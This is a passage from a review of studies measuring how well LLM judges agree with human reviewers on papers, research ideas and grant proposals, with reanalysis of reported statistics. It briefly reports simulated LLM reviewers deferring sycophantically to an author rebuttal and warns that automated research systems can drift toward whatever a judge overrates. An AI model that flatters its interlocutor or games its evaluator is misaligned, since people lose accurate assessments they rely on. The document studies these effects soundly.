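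### Trading variance for bias

Even in a fair comparison, a judge can agree with human reviewers more than they agree with each other and still be a poor guide to quality. Si and colleagues raise this objection when they warn of trading variance for bias. Averaging human reviews cancels much of the effect of each reviewer's personal preferences, but an LLM judge applies the same preferences to every paper. If it favours fluent prose or a long list of experiments, asking it again gives the same mistake. *The AI Scientist* provides a small example, in which averaging five LLM reviews reduced the variance but did not noticeably improve performance.

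Baumann and colleagues measured this kind of consistency on 60 papers from ICLR 2026. Scores from GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 correlated at 0.49 with each other, while human reviewers of the same papers correlated at 0.14. GPT's scores correlated with the human scores at 0.26, and Claude's at 0.12. If the two LLMs shared nothing except the human consensus, their expected correlation under this section's model would be about 0.26 × 0.12 / 0.14, or 0.22. Roughly the other half of their agreement comes from something the human reviewers do not respond to, which could be a superficial cue or a real strength that people overlook. All these figures are rough because the sample is only 60 papers.

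A bias of this kind at least lowers the judge's agreement with people, so a fair comparison can detect it. A bias that the judge shares with human reviewers is harder to find. If both give higher scores to papers with impressive-looking mathematics, the preference becomes part of the consensus value and raises the judge's v. Omar and colleagues describe this as a limitation of every test that relies on human ratings.

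In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026), 13 LLMs and three PhD students classified texts from 14 political science studies, using the same written instructions. The recent LLMs agreed with the students about as well as the students agreed with each other. LLM–student and student–student disagreements occurred largely on the same texts, and clearer instructions reduced both. This suggests that on yes-or-no questions with written definitions, many apparent LLM errors come from ambiguity in the text or the instructions. The result may not apply to scoring a paper's overall quality, which leaves far more room for personal standards.

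In reply to Si and colleagues, lower variance is worth having if the bias is small. For ICLR 2025, the error variance of one reviewer's score, as an estimate of the consensus value, is 0.67, and that of the mean of four reviewers is 0.17. Suppose a judge has no random error but has a bias that differs from paper to paper, with a variance of 0.30. Its score is then a better estimate than the mean of two reviewers, but worse than the mean of three. Adding the judge to four human reviewers, with suitable weights, lowers the error variance from 0.17 to 0.11, about as much as adding two more reviewers would. This would help a conference that is short of reviewers. However, averaging ten calls to the same judge would still leave an error variance of 0.30, while averaging ten reviewers would lower it to 0.07.

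How much the bias matters also depends on what the scores are for. When a researcher compares the average scores of two large groups, such as ideas written by people and ideas written by an LLM, random errors largely cancel but a preference for one group's style does not. With enough texts, that preference can produce a precise but wrong answer. The risk is greater when an automated research system uses the scores as feedback, because it can gradually move towards whatever the judge overrates. Si and colleagues also found that LLM judges agreed with people much less on research ideas than in the original studies, as one would expect if some of the earlier agreement depended on cues specific to the texts in those studies.

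## Agreement on papers submitted to conferences

Most of the evidence on LLM judges of science comes from ICLR, because it publishes scores and decisions for rejected papers as well as accepted ones. Some studies compare a model's decisions on past submissions with the conference's decisions, and others compare scores. A judge can agree well with one and poorly with the other. Few studies check the judge and a human against the same reference on the same papers.

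### The Automated Reviewer in *Nature*

The 2024 version of *The AI Scientist* reviewed papers with GPT-4o. The version in *Nature*, *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, uses o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025. The model writes five separate reviews under the NeurIPS guidelines, then acts as an area chair and combines them into one review with a verdict. The researchers tested this Automated Reviewer on 1,000 ICLR papers from 2017 to 2024, some of which may have been in o4-mini's training data, and on papers from 2025, which are too recent to have been included. The figures for human reviewers come from the two committees at NeurIPS 2021.

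| | Human committee, NeurIPS 2021 | Automated Reviewer, ICLR 2017–2024 | Automated Reviewer, ICLR 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66% | 69% | 66% |
| Accuracy | 73% | 65% | 63% |
| F1 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Share of rejected papers it accepts | 17% | 45% | 52% |
| Share of accepted papers it rejects | 52% | 17% | 17% |

Sakana AI, the company behind the project, concluded that the Automated Reviewer "matches human performance". Its balanced accuracy does match, but it makes nearly the opposite errors. A human committee rejects about half of the papers that the other committee accepts, and accepts few others. The Automated Reviewer accepts most of the accepted papers, but also about half of the rejected ones. Since 44% of the papers in the 2025 sample had been accepted, it must have accepted about two-thirds of the whole sample, which is too many for a selective conference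 to use its verdicts as they stand.

This leniency also explains the higher F1. Accepting every paper in the 2025 sample would give an F1 of 0.61. If only about a quarter of the papers had been accepted, as at NeurIPS, the Automated Reviewer would have an F1 of about 0.50 with the same error rates, matching the human committee. On the older papers, its accuracy was 65%, the same as rejecting every paper would give.

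Balanced accuracy is the better basis for a comparison. The human figure comes from a full committee of several reviewers and an area chair, which is a demanding standard for an LLM judge. That committee also had no part in the decision it was compared with. But the two figures cover different submissions, conferences and years, and the comparison "is not exact", according to the *Nature* paper. One set of submissions may have been easier to sort.

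The human committees also had to be selective, which lowers their balanced accuracy. In the earlier model of reviewer scores, with normally distributed scores, a NeurIPS committee that could accept 40% of papers would reach about 70% instead of 67%. In the same model, even a judge that knew every paper's consensus value would match one committee's decisions with a balanced accuracy of only about 75% to 78%, depending on how many papers the judge accepted. So 66% is a little more than halfway from guessing to that limit.

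o4-mini's verdicts therefore agree with ICLR decisions well above chance, and roughly as well as one NeurIPS committee agrees with another. The test cannot show which agreement is closer, because the margin of error is 3 points for the 2025 result and about 4 for the human one, which could easily hide a real difference of a few points.

Sakana AI also wrote that the results suggest the Automated Reviewer is as reliable as human reviewers at scoring papers. That claim goes further than the benchmark, which tests only verdicts. This matters because the project uses scores as well as verdicts to compare papers written by different versions of its system.

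### Closeness to human scores at ICLR 2026

Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) compared scores directly in *Style Over Substance?*, a study of how writing style affects LLM reviewers. They randomly drew 12 accepted and 12 rejected papers from each of ICLR 2026's 21 subject areas, 504 in all. They removed the authors' names, the figures and everything after the references, then asked three models to review each paper and rate it from 1 to 10.

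For each paper, they set aside one human reviewer and averaged the scores of the others. They then measured how far the held-out reviewer and each LLM were from that same average, with all scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Closeness is 1 minus the distance, so a perfect match scores 1.

| Reviewer | Closeness to the other reviewers' mean | Brier score for predicting acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.882 | 0.215 |
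| One human reviewer | 0.835 | not measured |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.811 | 0.243 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.791 | 0.238 |
| A 50% chance for every paper | not applicable | 0.250 |

Claude's scores were on average 11.8% of the scale away from the reference, compared with about 17% for the human reviewer. But a judge that gave every paper the average human score would be about 11% to 13% away, if a single reviewer's reliability is between 0.18 (Baumann and colleagues) and 0.33 (Huang and Zhou). Claude's distance is within that range, so the fact that it was closer to the reference than the human reviewer is not evidence of better judgement.

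The rating scales also differed, because ICLR 2026 reviewers could give only even numbers from 0 to 10, while the models could give any whole number from 1 to 10. A reviewer who thinks a paper deserves a 5 has to give it a 4 or a 6, so a model that gives it a 5 will be one point off even though the reviewer would have chosen the same score.

The conference's decisions give better evidence that Claude's scores carry information. Claude's scores predicted acceptance with an AUC of 0.71, where guessing would give 0.5. Macharla Vasu and colleagues also converted the models' scores into probabilities of acceptance, fitting the conversion on four-fifths of the papers and testing it on the rest. They measured the error with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Claude's Brier score was 14% lower than that of a constant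 50% prediction, and the other two models' scores were at most 5% lower.

GPT-5.5's scores were closer to the human scores than Gemini's were, but Gemini's predicted acceptance slightly better. A model can score papers close to the reviewers' numbers without being the best at telling good papers from bad ones. When each model reviewed ten papers ten times each, Gemini's ratings of the same paper had a standard deviation of 1.24 points, against about 0.5 for the other two models. Averaging several reviews might therefore improve Gemini's results more than theirs.

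### Accepted papers and outstanding papers

In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) asked whether LLM judges can also separate good papers from the best ones. They took 300 ICLR 2026 submissions: 100 chosen for talks (orals), 100 accepted as posters and 100 rejected. They matched the groups by topic so that a model couldn't succeed just by knowing which topics were popular. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each reviewed every paper once, using the conference's rating scale.

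All three models rated accepted papers higher than rejected ones. GPT and Claude gave accepted papers a median rating of 6 and rejected papers a 4, while Gemini's medians were 8 and 6. Human reviewers also rated orals significantly higher than posters, which none of the models did. The human medians were 6.5 for orals, 5.33 for posters and 4 for rejected papers.

The statistics from the paper's significance tests fit a comparison of 100 accepted papers with 50 rejected ones, not the 200 and 100 it states. Dividing the Mann–Whitney U statistic by the product of the two group sizes gives an AUC. With 100 and 50 papers, the AUCs are 0.79 for GPT, 0.75 for Claude, 0.69 for Gemini and 0.92 for the average human score. The LLM values are similar to the 0.71 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the 0.75 that Jiang and Ng reported for their system on ICLR 2025. The human value is not a fair target for the LLMs,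 because the human scores influenced the acceptance decisions.

Human scores also separate orals from posters partly because papers are chosen as orals for their high scores. An independent group of people might not do much better than the LLMs, since the two NeurIPS 2021 committees agreed so little on which papers to highlight. The models also had few ratings to choose from and never used 0 or 10, so many orals and posters tied. If the tests used only 50 papers per group, they could have missed a moderate difference. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez themselves warn against concluding that LLMs cannot recognise excellent work.

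### A panel of simulated reviewers

In *ReviewerToo*, Sahu, Larochelle and colleagues (2025) report the highest accuracy in this group of studies. They prompted gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to play reviewers with different outlooks, such as a theorist who looks for formal rigour or an empiricist who looks for careful experiments. Another agent wrote a reply on the authors' behalf. A "metareviewer" then read everything, checked the reviewers' claims against the paper and gave a verdict. On 1,963 ICLR 2025 submissions, the metareviewer with the full panel of reviewers matched the conference's accept-or-reject decision 81.8% of the time, compared with 83.9% for the average human reviewer.

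The human figure is for a single reviewer, while the LLM figure combines a whole panel. Single simulated reviewers with balanced outlooks reached only 68% to 72%, well below the average human. However, each human's score helped produce the decision it was checked against. The average human's balanced accuracy here was 84%, whereas an entire independent committee reached only 66% at NeurIPS. Some of that gap must come from the reviewers' influence on the decision, although the choice of papers also matters.

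Sahu and colleagues included all the orals and spotlights (another category of highlighted paper) but only a tenth of the posters. Highlighted papers therefore made up two-thirds of the accepted papers in the sample, compared with 16% at the conference. Nearly half of the papers counted as rejected had been withdrawn by their authors, and withdrawn papers tend to have low scores. The sample therefore had fewer borderline cases, which made the task easier for both people and models. Because of this, the difference between the 81.8% and the Automated Reviewer's 63% doesn't show that one system is better.

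Accuracy also depends heavily on which simulated reviewers are included and how their reviews are combined. A metareviewer that read only the three best reviewers reached 74.8%. Adding the framework's base reviewers to those three lowered accuracy to 61.2%, yet including the whole panel raised it to 81.8%. A majority vote of the whole panel gave 75.1%. The paper compares all these versions on the same submissions, so the best one probably benefited from some luck, and testing it on new papers would give a better estimate of its accuracy.

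The simulated reviewers agreed much less with individual human reviewers, with a Cohen's kappa of only about 0.1 to 0.2. They also did worse after reading the reply written for the authors, mainly because they accepted more papers that the conference had rejected. Sahu and colleagues suspect sycophancy, the tendency of LLMs to defer to whoever they are talking to.

### Correlations on small samples

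Correlations with human scores vary so widely between studies that no single figure is typical. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) compares reviews of 50 ICLR papers by GPT, Llama and Qwen models. One model's scores correlated at 0.62 with the mean human score and another's at −0.01. With only 50 papers, the margin of error puts the higher figure between about 0.41 and 0.77, so the gap between the two models is real, though its exact size is uncertain. A finding about one LLM judge may not hold for another, even on the same papers.

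The choice of papers can matter just as much. *LLM-REVal* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.50 between its review agent and human reviewers on 100 ICLR 2025 submissions. Half were rejected papers with scores from 1 to 4, and half were accepted papers with scores from 6 to 9, so the sample left out the middle of the scale, where reviewers disagree most about what to accept. Selecting papers this way raises the correlation. If r is the correlation across all papers, and the selected papers' human scores are u times as spread out, the correlation in the sample becomes

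r(sample) = u × r / √(1 + (u² − 1) × r²)

provided that the judge's scores follow the human ones along a straight line with even scatter. If u were 1.5, for example, a correlation of 0.50 in the sample would mean only 0.36 across all submissions.

Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, show how easy it can be to tell the highest-rated papers from the lowest-rated ones. They counted the comments that AI review systems made rather than asking for scores, assuming that weaker papers attract more criticism, and checked how often the weaker of two papers got more comments. The papers came from ICLR and NeurIPS in 2021 and 2022. Their best system, OpenAIReview running on GPT-5.5, was right for 94% of pairs when one paper came from the 30 with the highest human scores and the other from the 30 with the lowest. A single prompt to DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a much cheaper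 model, got 100%.

When the pairs instead contrasted highlighted papers with randomly chosen rejected ones, accuracy fell to 66% for the best system and 60% for the single prompt. These figures come from a subset of 74 papers spread over several such tests, and the 66% could be no better than chance, since its error range is 40% to 89%. The headline result of 83% pools these tests with others, including one that uses citations. The study shows that the amount of criticism carries some information about quality, but it doesn't show how LLMs compare with people because it had no human baseline.

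*Beyond Imitation* (2026) also uses the written review instead of the score. An LLM reads the review and predicts the score the paper received. For one AI review system, the predictions correlated with the human scores at between 0.33 and 0.54 across NeurIPS 2024, ICML 2025 and ICLR 2025. The conferences' publication rules could explain some of that variation. According to the *Nature* paper, ICLR is the only major machine-learning conference that releases all its decisions. When a conference publishes fewer of its rejected papers, there is a narrower range of quality to predict.

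Baumann and colleagues' comparison of single AI and human reviewers is better designed than most of these studies, though it covers only 60 papers. Pooling GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, they found a correlation of 0.147 between an AI and a human reviewer, against 0.137 between two human reviewers. An LLM therefore predicted a reviewer's score about as well as another human reviewer did, but both predicted it poorly. Jiang and Ng also found nearly equal correlations for the two pairings, 0.42 and 0.41, though theirs were much higher. One reason for the difference is that Baumann and colleagues used scores from before the authors' replies and the discussion that follows, which tends to bring reviewers' scores closer together.

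### Agreement on what is wrong with a paper

Two reviewers can give a paper the same score for different reasons. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez sorted the weaknesses named in the ICLR 2026 reviews into 14 themes. The LLM reviews more often mentioned missing comparisons with other methods, while the human reviews more often mentioned how much computation a method needed. When Nguyen and colleagues compared human and AI reviewers, the humans wrote 39% of all the comments but 80% of those about the paper as a whole, such as whether its idea was new. The AI systems concentrated on claims, experiments and mathematical details.

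In the largest real deployment, described in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) generated an AI review for each of 22,977 papers for AAAI's 2026 conference. They deliberately left out ratings and recommendations, so the pilot cannot show whether an LLM's scores agree with human ones. Instead, they surveyed authors, reviewers and senior committee members, and received 5,834 responses. Respondents rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria, including finding technical errors, but also thought the AI reviews were more likely to dwell on minor issues and to contain technical errors of their own. The survey was voluntary and everyone knew which reviews came from the AI, so strong opinions in either direction may have affected the results.

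Among the reviewers and committee members, 47% agreed that the AI review had found problems a person would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it had missed points a person would probably have caught. Only 14% said it had changed their evaluation of the paper. Even so, committee members could read the AI review before deciding, so AAAI's 2026 decisions are not a fully independent reference for testing similar models.

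### What public review data cannot settle

LLM judges may have been trained on the public data used to test them. A model trained on a paper's reviews, or on many later papers praising it, could reproduce the verdict without judging the work. This is a particular concern for Nguyen and colleagues' results, because they used recent models to review papers from 2021 and 2022. In the *Nature* paper, the Automated Reviewer's balanced accuracy was only 3 points lower on papers from after the training cutoff. That difference is within the margins of error and could also come from the change of year, so training exposure does not seem to explain most of the system's success.

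The ICLR 2026 studies reduced this risk by choosing models with earlier training cutoffs. Macharla Vasu and colleagues required a cutoff before 2026 to rule out knowledge of the decisions. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez chose models whose training data ended before the submission period, so they should not have seen the reviews either. Both studies also removed labels that could reveal the outcome from the PDFs. The final version of an accepted paper may still contain improvements that its reviewers asked for, so a judge that reads this version has an easier task than the original reviewers had.

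Public data also rarely offer a fair human baseline for decisions, because the available scores come from the reviewers who influenced the outcome. Testing an LLM on papers that a second committee has also judged would solve this. But according to the *Nature* paper, the 2021 NeurIPS experiment is the only modern one with two committees, and NeurIPS does not release all its decisions. The researchers therefore had to take the human figure from NeurIPS and the LLM figure from ICLR. Comparisons of scores with one reviewer held out don't have this problem.

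Baumann and colleagues reported AI-generated reviews at ICLR 2026. These reviews affect even the best-designed comparisons on that year's papers. If a model similar to the judge wrote some of the "human" reviews, judge–human agreement would rise without the judge being any better.

Nearly all these results come from machine learning. Papers in that field follow a common format, often report results on shared benchmarks and are plentiful in the public text that developers use for training data. This could make them easier for an LLM to assess than a clinical trial or a historical monograph. Reviewers in other fields may also agree with each other more or less than ICLR's do, which would change both the highest agreement an LLM judge could reach with them and the level of human agreement it has to match.

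## Agreement on research ideas and grant proposals

A research idea or grant proposal describes only planned work, so reviewers can't check its claims against results as they can with a conference paper. They have to estimate how likely the plan is to work and how valuable it would be if it did, and two competent people can easily differ on both. Human scores for ideas and proposals should therefore be noisier than scores for papers, which lowers the agreement any judge can reach. An LLM judge also has less evidence to assess, since there are no results tables.

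Grant reviewers seem to agree with each other less than reviewers of conference papers do. Thelwall and colleagues cite a study of 4,000 British social science proposals in which reviewers' scores correlated at about 0.2. Huang and Zhou report a correlation of 0.327 for ICLR 2025 papers.

### The 2024 experiment on ideas

Si and colleagues measured agreement on research ideas as part of an experiment on whether an LLM can produce better ideas than researchers. Forty-nine researchers each wrote an idea about prompting language models. An LLM system generated ideas on the same topics and selected 49 of them. The first author also picked 49 by hand from the system's output, 17 of which the system had selected too. An LLM then rewrote all the ideas in one style to hide who had written them. Seventy-nine reviewers wrote 298 reviews, two to four per idea.

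Si and colleagues measured human consistency by randomly splitting each idea's reviewers in half. They used one half's scores to pick the top and bottom quarter of the ideas, checked how often the other half agreed, and averaged the result over 20 splits. For the LLM judges, they picked the top and bottom quarter by the average score from all reviewers, then checked whether each judge scored those ideas on the correct side of that judge's median. Guessing would give 50% in both cases.

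| Who is judging | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Human reviewers, ICLR 2024 papers | 71.9% |
| Human reviewers, research ideas | 56.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, comparing pairs of ideas | 53.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scoring ideas directly | 51.7% |
| GPT-4o, scoring ideas directly | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o, comparing pairs of ideas | 45.0% |
| Reviewer from *The AI Scientist*, research ideas | 43.3% |

Every LLM judge did worse than the human reviewers, and Si and colleagues concluded that LLMs could not yet evaluate ideas reliably. The comparison slightly favours the LLMs, because they were compared with the average of all the reviews, which is a steadier reference than the average of half the reviews used for the humans.

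But the test was small. It probably contained 60 ideas, since all five LLM percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 60. If so, Claude's best result was 32 correct and the reviewer from *The AI Scientist* got 26, while random guessing would average 30. The margin of error is about 13 percentage points, so none of these results can be distinguished from chance or from the human figure. The human figure is not clearly above chance either, because splitting the same reviews 20 times does not increase the number of ideas tested.

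The test does show that none of the judges came close to the best possible result. If the scores from the second half of the reviewers were also split at the median, 56.1% corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.12 between the halves, which contained little more than one reviewer each. Even with reviews that noisy, a judge that scored every idea at its consensus value would get about 74% right.

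The reviewers' overall scores correlated at 0.85 with excitement and 0.73 with novelty, but at only 0.10 with feasibility. A judge that gave a lot of weight to feasibility would have disagreed with these reviewers, even if its assessments were sound.

Si and colleagues found that the ideas their first author picked by hand averaged 5.34 overall, against 4.85 for those their LLM sorter picked. This is a second reason for caution about LLM judges, though the gap is about as large as its margin of error and depends on one person's choices.

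### What lies behind "poorly calibrated"

Si and colleagues called LLMs poorly calibrated after trying to build their sorter on direct predictions for the 1,200 ICLR submissions, all about language models. The main text reports no measurements from these attempts, such as a mean offset, an average error or a comparison of predicted with actual acceptance rates, so "poorly calibrated" could mean that the scores were too high, too bunched together or simply wrong. This is some evidence for the second of the two claims, but it is an informal observation by people who tried the method and gave up on it.

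Si and colleagues converted ICLR papers into the format of project proposals, randomly paired accepted papers with rejected ones, and asked LLMs which of the two had been accepted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 71.4% of the time, Claude 3 Opus 63.5% and GPT-4o 61.1%. They turned such comparisons into a ranking with a Swiss-system tournament, in which each idea is compared with others that have a similar number of wins. After five rounds, the ten highest-ranked papers had an average review score of 6.42 and the ten lowest 4.69. They chose five rounds because that number gave the widest gap on these same papers, so the gap is probably slightly inflated.

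The 71.4% does not show how much the pairwise format helped, because there is no matching figure for direct scores. An accuracy of 71.4% on random pairs is about equivalent to an AUC of 0.71, which Claude Sonnet 4.6 later reached with ordinary ratings in the study by Macharla Vasu and colleagues, though on different papers. On the research ideas, comparing pairs worked slightly better than scoring for Claude but worse for GPT-4o.

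Claude's accuracy fell from 71.4% on papers to 53.3% on ideas. Noisy reviews account for part of the drop. By a rough calculation, a judge that tracked the consensus on ideas as well as Claude did on papers would score only in the low 60s. The rest of the drop could be chance, since there were 60 ideas. The papers may also have been easier for reasons unrelated to judgement. ICLR had announced its decisions months before Anthropic released this version of Claude, so the training data could have included them. A "proposal" derived from a finished paper can also reflect what its authors learned by doing the work.

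### Newer judges

In *IdeaScientist*, Liu, Tao and colleagues (2026) compared much newer models with experts because they needed a judge for the machine-learning proposals their system writes. Two experts rated 50 proposals from nine systems on seven dimensions, and five LLMs rated the same proposals. The two experts' scores correlated at 0.56 with each other, and the three best LLMs' scores correlated at 0.51 to 0.59 with the experts' mean. Liu and colleagues call LLM judges a reasonable proxy for expert assessment.

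The judges were again compared with the mean of two experts, which is an easier target than a single expert because it is more reliable (0.72 versus 0.56). After correction for reliability, the best judge correlates with the expert consensus at about 0.59 / √0.72, or 0.70, compared with √0.56, or 0.75, for one expert. The third-best judge correlates with the consensus at only about 0.60. The best judge's expected correlation with a single expert is 0.52, slightly below the 0.56 between the two experts.

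That is still much better than the 2024 result, but it is uncertain. With 50 proposals and a measured correlation of 0.56, the true value could be anywhere from about 0.33 to 0.73, and luck probably raised the score of the best of the five judges. The experts also agreed with each other far more than Si and colleagues' reviewers did. The proposals came from nine systems of unequal strength, so they probably varied widely in quality, which makes them easier for both people and LLMs to rank.

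The LLM judges agreed with one another more than with the experts. Each judge's scores for individual proposals correlated at 0.67 to 0.78 with the mean scores of the other four. If the judges had only the experts' consensus in common, these correlations should be about 0.6 at most on a similar set of proposals. The judges seem to share some preferences that the experts don't have.

### What 20 to 60 ideas can establish

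Other recent projects check their judges on even fewer texts. In *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs*, Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) had three PhD students from their own group rate 20 ideas for quality and two kinds of novelty. They report both the judge's rank correlation with the students' mean rating and the average correlation between two students. The last two columns of the table below apply the same correction for averaging.

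| What they rated | Judge and the students' mean | Two students | Judge and the consensus (estimate) | One student and the consensus (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.71 |
| Novelty compared with the papers supplied | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| Novelty compared with the wider literature | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.87 | 0.38 |

The LLMs appear worse than a student at judging quality and better at judging novelty, even after the correction. But with 20 ideas, the 0.31 could be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.7, and the 0.68 from about 0.3 to 0.9. The estimates in the last two columns are even less certain, because each combines two such numbers.

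Wang and colleagues also ran the same novelty judge, GPT-5.6-Luna, on 277 ideas from a public benchmark with reference scores. The correlation was 0.17, and the best of the six GPT-5.6 set-ups they tried reached 0.21. With this larger sample, the uncertainty range around 0.17 is about 0.05 to 0.28, which hardly overlaps with the range for the 20 ideas. The difference is therefore probably not just chance, and the ideas or the people who supplied the reference scores probably differ too. A judge that agrees well with the reference scores for a research group's own 20 ideas may agree poorly with those for someone else's ideas.

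In *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science*, Kargupta, Cucerzan and colleagues (2026) compared proposals in pairs instead of scoring them. Two people chose which proposal in each pair had more potential impact and which was more original. They agreed with each other on 80.0% of the pairs for impact and 86.7% for originality. The LLM judges agreed with the human verdicts 76.7% of the time on impact and 72.4% on originality. These rates are comparable because the LLM judges were checked against each person's separate verdicts, not an average. The difference on impact is very small, and with only 60 human verdicts, apparently on 30 pairs, even the 14-point difference on originality could be due to chance.

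*IdeaTaste* (2026) describes a judge with a narrower task, deciding whether two summaries describe the same idea. Three people answered the same questions as the judge about 40 pairs of summaries. For the research plan, the judge matched their majority answer on 29 of the 40 pairs (72.5%). On most parts of the summaries, its agreement with the majority was at least as high as the three people's agreement with each other, although a majority, like a mean, is easier to match than one person.

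Samples of this size are large enough to detect a judge that doesn't work at all. With 20 texts, a measured correlation of 0.5 is just distinguishable from zero, and with 60, the true correlation is probably between 0.28 and 0.67. But these samples are too small to show that a judge is as good as an expert, because the differences in correlation are usually 0.1 or less. Reliably distinguishing a correlation of 0.5 from one of 0.6 takes several hundred texts.

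### Grant applications

Funders have samples that large, but they keep unsuccessful proposals and their scores confidential. Thelwall and colleagues got access to 2,267 applications from four UK funding calls, inside a secure system with no internet connection, so they could use only open-weight models of moderate size. The best was Gemma 3 27B, a Google model now well behind the leading ones. They ran it ten times on each application with varied prompts and averaged the scores.

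The model's rank correlation with the mean reviewer score was 0.26, a little above the 0.24 between two reviewers. When Thelwall and colleagues compared the model with one reviewer at a time, its correlation fell to 0.19, and it was below the human figure in all four calls. The model's correlation with the consensus is about 0.38, compared with 0.49 for a single reviewer. A funder that used the model to pick the better of two applications would agree with the reviewers' mean scores 57% to 61% of the time.

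Agreement with the funding panels was weaker. The model's scores correlated at 0.14 with those of individual panel members, whose scores correlated at 0.38 with each other. Unlike the model, the members had seen the reviewers' scores and comments. The model was also given only the vision and approach sections of each application, although its prompt still included the funder's criteria on the team, ethics and costs. Thelwall and colleagues reasonably regard their correlations as conservative.

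In the second grant study, *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, Sandström and Thelwall (2026) had LLMs score 142 applications for Swedish medical fellowships from 1994. The applications come from a famous set that Wennerås and Wold used in a 1997 *Nature* paper, which reported that women had to be substantially more productive than men to get the same scores. Sandström and Thelwall scanned the printouts and translated the Swedish ones. They also repeated the year several times in the prompt so that the models wouldn't mark the proposals down as out of date.

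The models' scores had an average rank correlation of 0.22 with the experts' scores. Gemma 3 27B again had the highest correlation, 0.33, when given only the title and summary. Giving models the complete proposal made no clear difference. Sandström and Thelwall describe the scores as pattern-based guesses, not evaluations in any meaningful sense.

When two expert panels scored the same application, their scores had a correlation of 0.62. This is a high standard, because a panel's score should be more reliable than one reviewer's. But the estimate comes from only 26 applications, and the true correlation could be as low as 0.32, so the true gap between the best model and a panel might be small.

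The models were also at a disadvantage because they had to rate the applicant's competence from text without personal information, while the human reviewers knew who was applying and may have known them personally. Given what Wennerås and Wold found, some of what the reviewers knew seems to have made their scores less fair. A judge that ignored the applicant's sex would therefore agree less with these scores.

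### Comparing every pair of proposals

The highest correlations for proposals come from the Spallation Neutron Source at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, where scientists apply for time on the instruments. Each proposal gets at most three reviewers, and each reviewer reads at most nine proposals, so the final ranking compares scores from people who have read different proposals. *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities* (Ding, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) argues that comparing proposals directly in pairs is better, but that the number of pairs grows too quickly for people to do it. N proposals make N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so 50 proposals make 1,225. Gemini 2.5 Flash can compare them for about half a cent a pair.

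Ding and colleagues had Gemini compare every pair of proposals in each application round, over 20 rounds and three instruments. They turned the wins and losses into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every proposal a strength s so that

probability that i beats j = s(i) / (s(i) + s(j))

and finds the strengths that best fit the results. The rank correlation with the human ranking was between 0.2 and 0.8 in individual rounds, and typically around 0.6. Much of that variation is to be expected by chance. With 40 proposals in a round, a true correlation of 0.6 would usually produce values between about 0.35 and 0.77.

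A correlation of 0.6 could be a very good result. If each proposal has three reviewers, a fourth reviewer's scores would correlate at 0.6 with their mean only when the reliability of one reviewer's score was about 0.49, twice the UK figure. But Ding and colleagues don't report how far the reviewers at Oak Ridge agreed with each other, so we can't tell whether Gemini did better or worse than a single reviewer.

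Ding and colleagues' treatment of ties also raises the correlation. They used Gemini's preferences to break ties in the human scores, and the human scores to break ties in Gemini's ranking. With so few reviewers per proposal, ties in the human scores may have been common. They also report that the correlations rise to 0.5 or more after they remove the 10% of proposals on which the two rankings disagree most. Removing disagreements makes any two rankings look more alike, so the increase is not further evidence about the judge.

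| Proposals | Judge | Judge and the mean human score | Judge and one person | Two people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK grants, reviewers (Thelwall and colleagues) | Gemma 3 27B | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| UK grants, panel members (Thelwall and colleagues) | Gemma 3 27B | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| Swedish fellowships (Sandström and Thelwall) | Gemma 3 27B, best result | 0.33 | not reported | 0.62 (two panels) |
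| Neutron experiments (Ding and colleagues) | Gemini 2.5 Flash, all pairs | 0.2 to 0.8 | not reported | not reported |

### Why these studies use only the ranking

All three groups set absolute scores aside. Ding and colleagues did so because an instrument has a fixed amount of time, so the facility has to take the best proposals however good the batch is overall. The two groups that studied grants give the same reason, since a funder funds proposals in ranked order until the money runs out, but they also found the scores unusable.

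In the UK study, Gemma 3 27B's average score was 0.3 to 0.8 points above the reviewers' on a six-point scale, and its scores were less than half as spread out. Thelwall and colleagues therefore rejected measures such as the average error and relied on rank correlation alone. Sandström and Thelwall considered the intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement that takes the level of the scores into account, but dropped it because the models mostly gave one high score instead of following the descriptions of the scale.

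The level of the scores also depends on which LLM is judging. Wang and colleagues had three LLMs score the quality of the same 900 ideas. The intraclass correlation was 0.55 ignoring constant differences between the LLMs and 0.20 including them.

A ranking is enough for some uses. Sandström and Thelwall describe how the Spanish foundation la Caixa uses an LLM to pick out the weakest applications, which two experts then check quickly. The foundation rejects one of these without a full review only if both experts also judge it weak. But a funder that wants to leave money unspent when no proposal is good enough, or to compare proposals from separate calls, needs scores that mean the same thing each time. The rank correlations in these studies don't show whether LLM scores are consistent in this way.

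## Agreement on long research reports and answers

Deep-research tools, such as those of OpenAI, Google and Perplexity, answer a question by searching the web or the scientific literature and writing a report of several thousand words with citations. No conference or funder reviews these reports, so researchers checking an LLM judge have to collect expert judgments themselves. They usually show experts two or more reports on the same question, ask which is better, and count how often the LLM judge makes the same choice.

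### Six hundred pairs of reports

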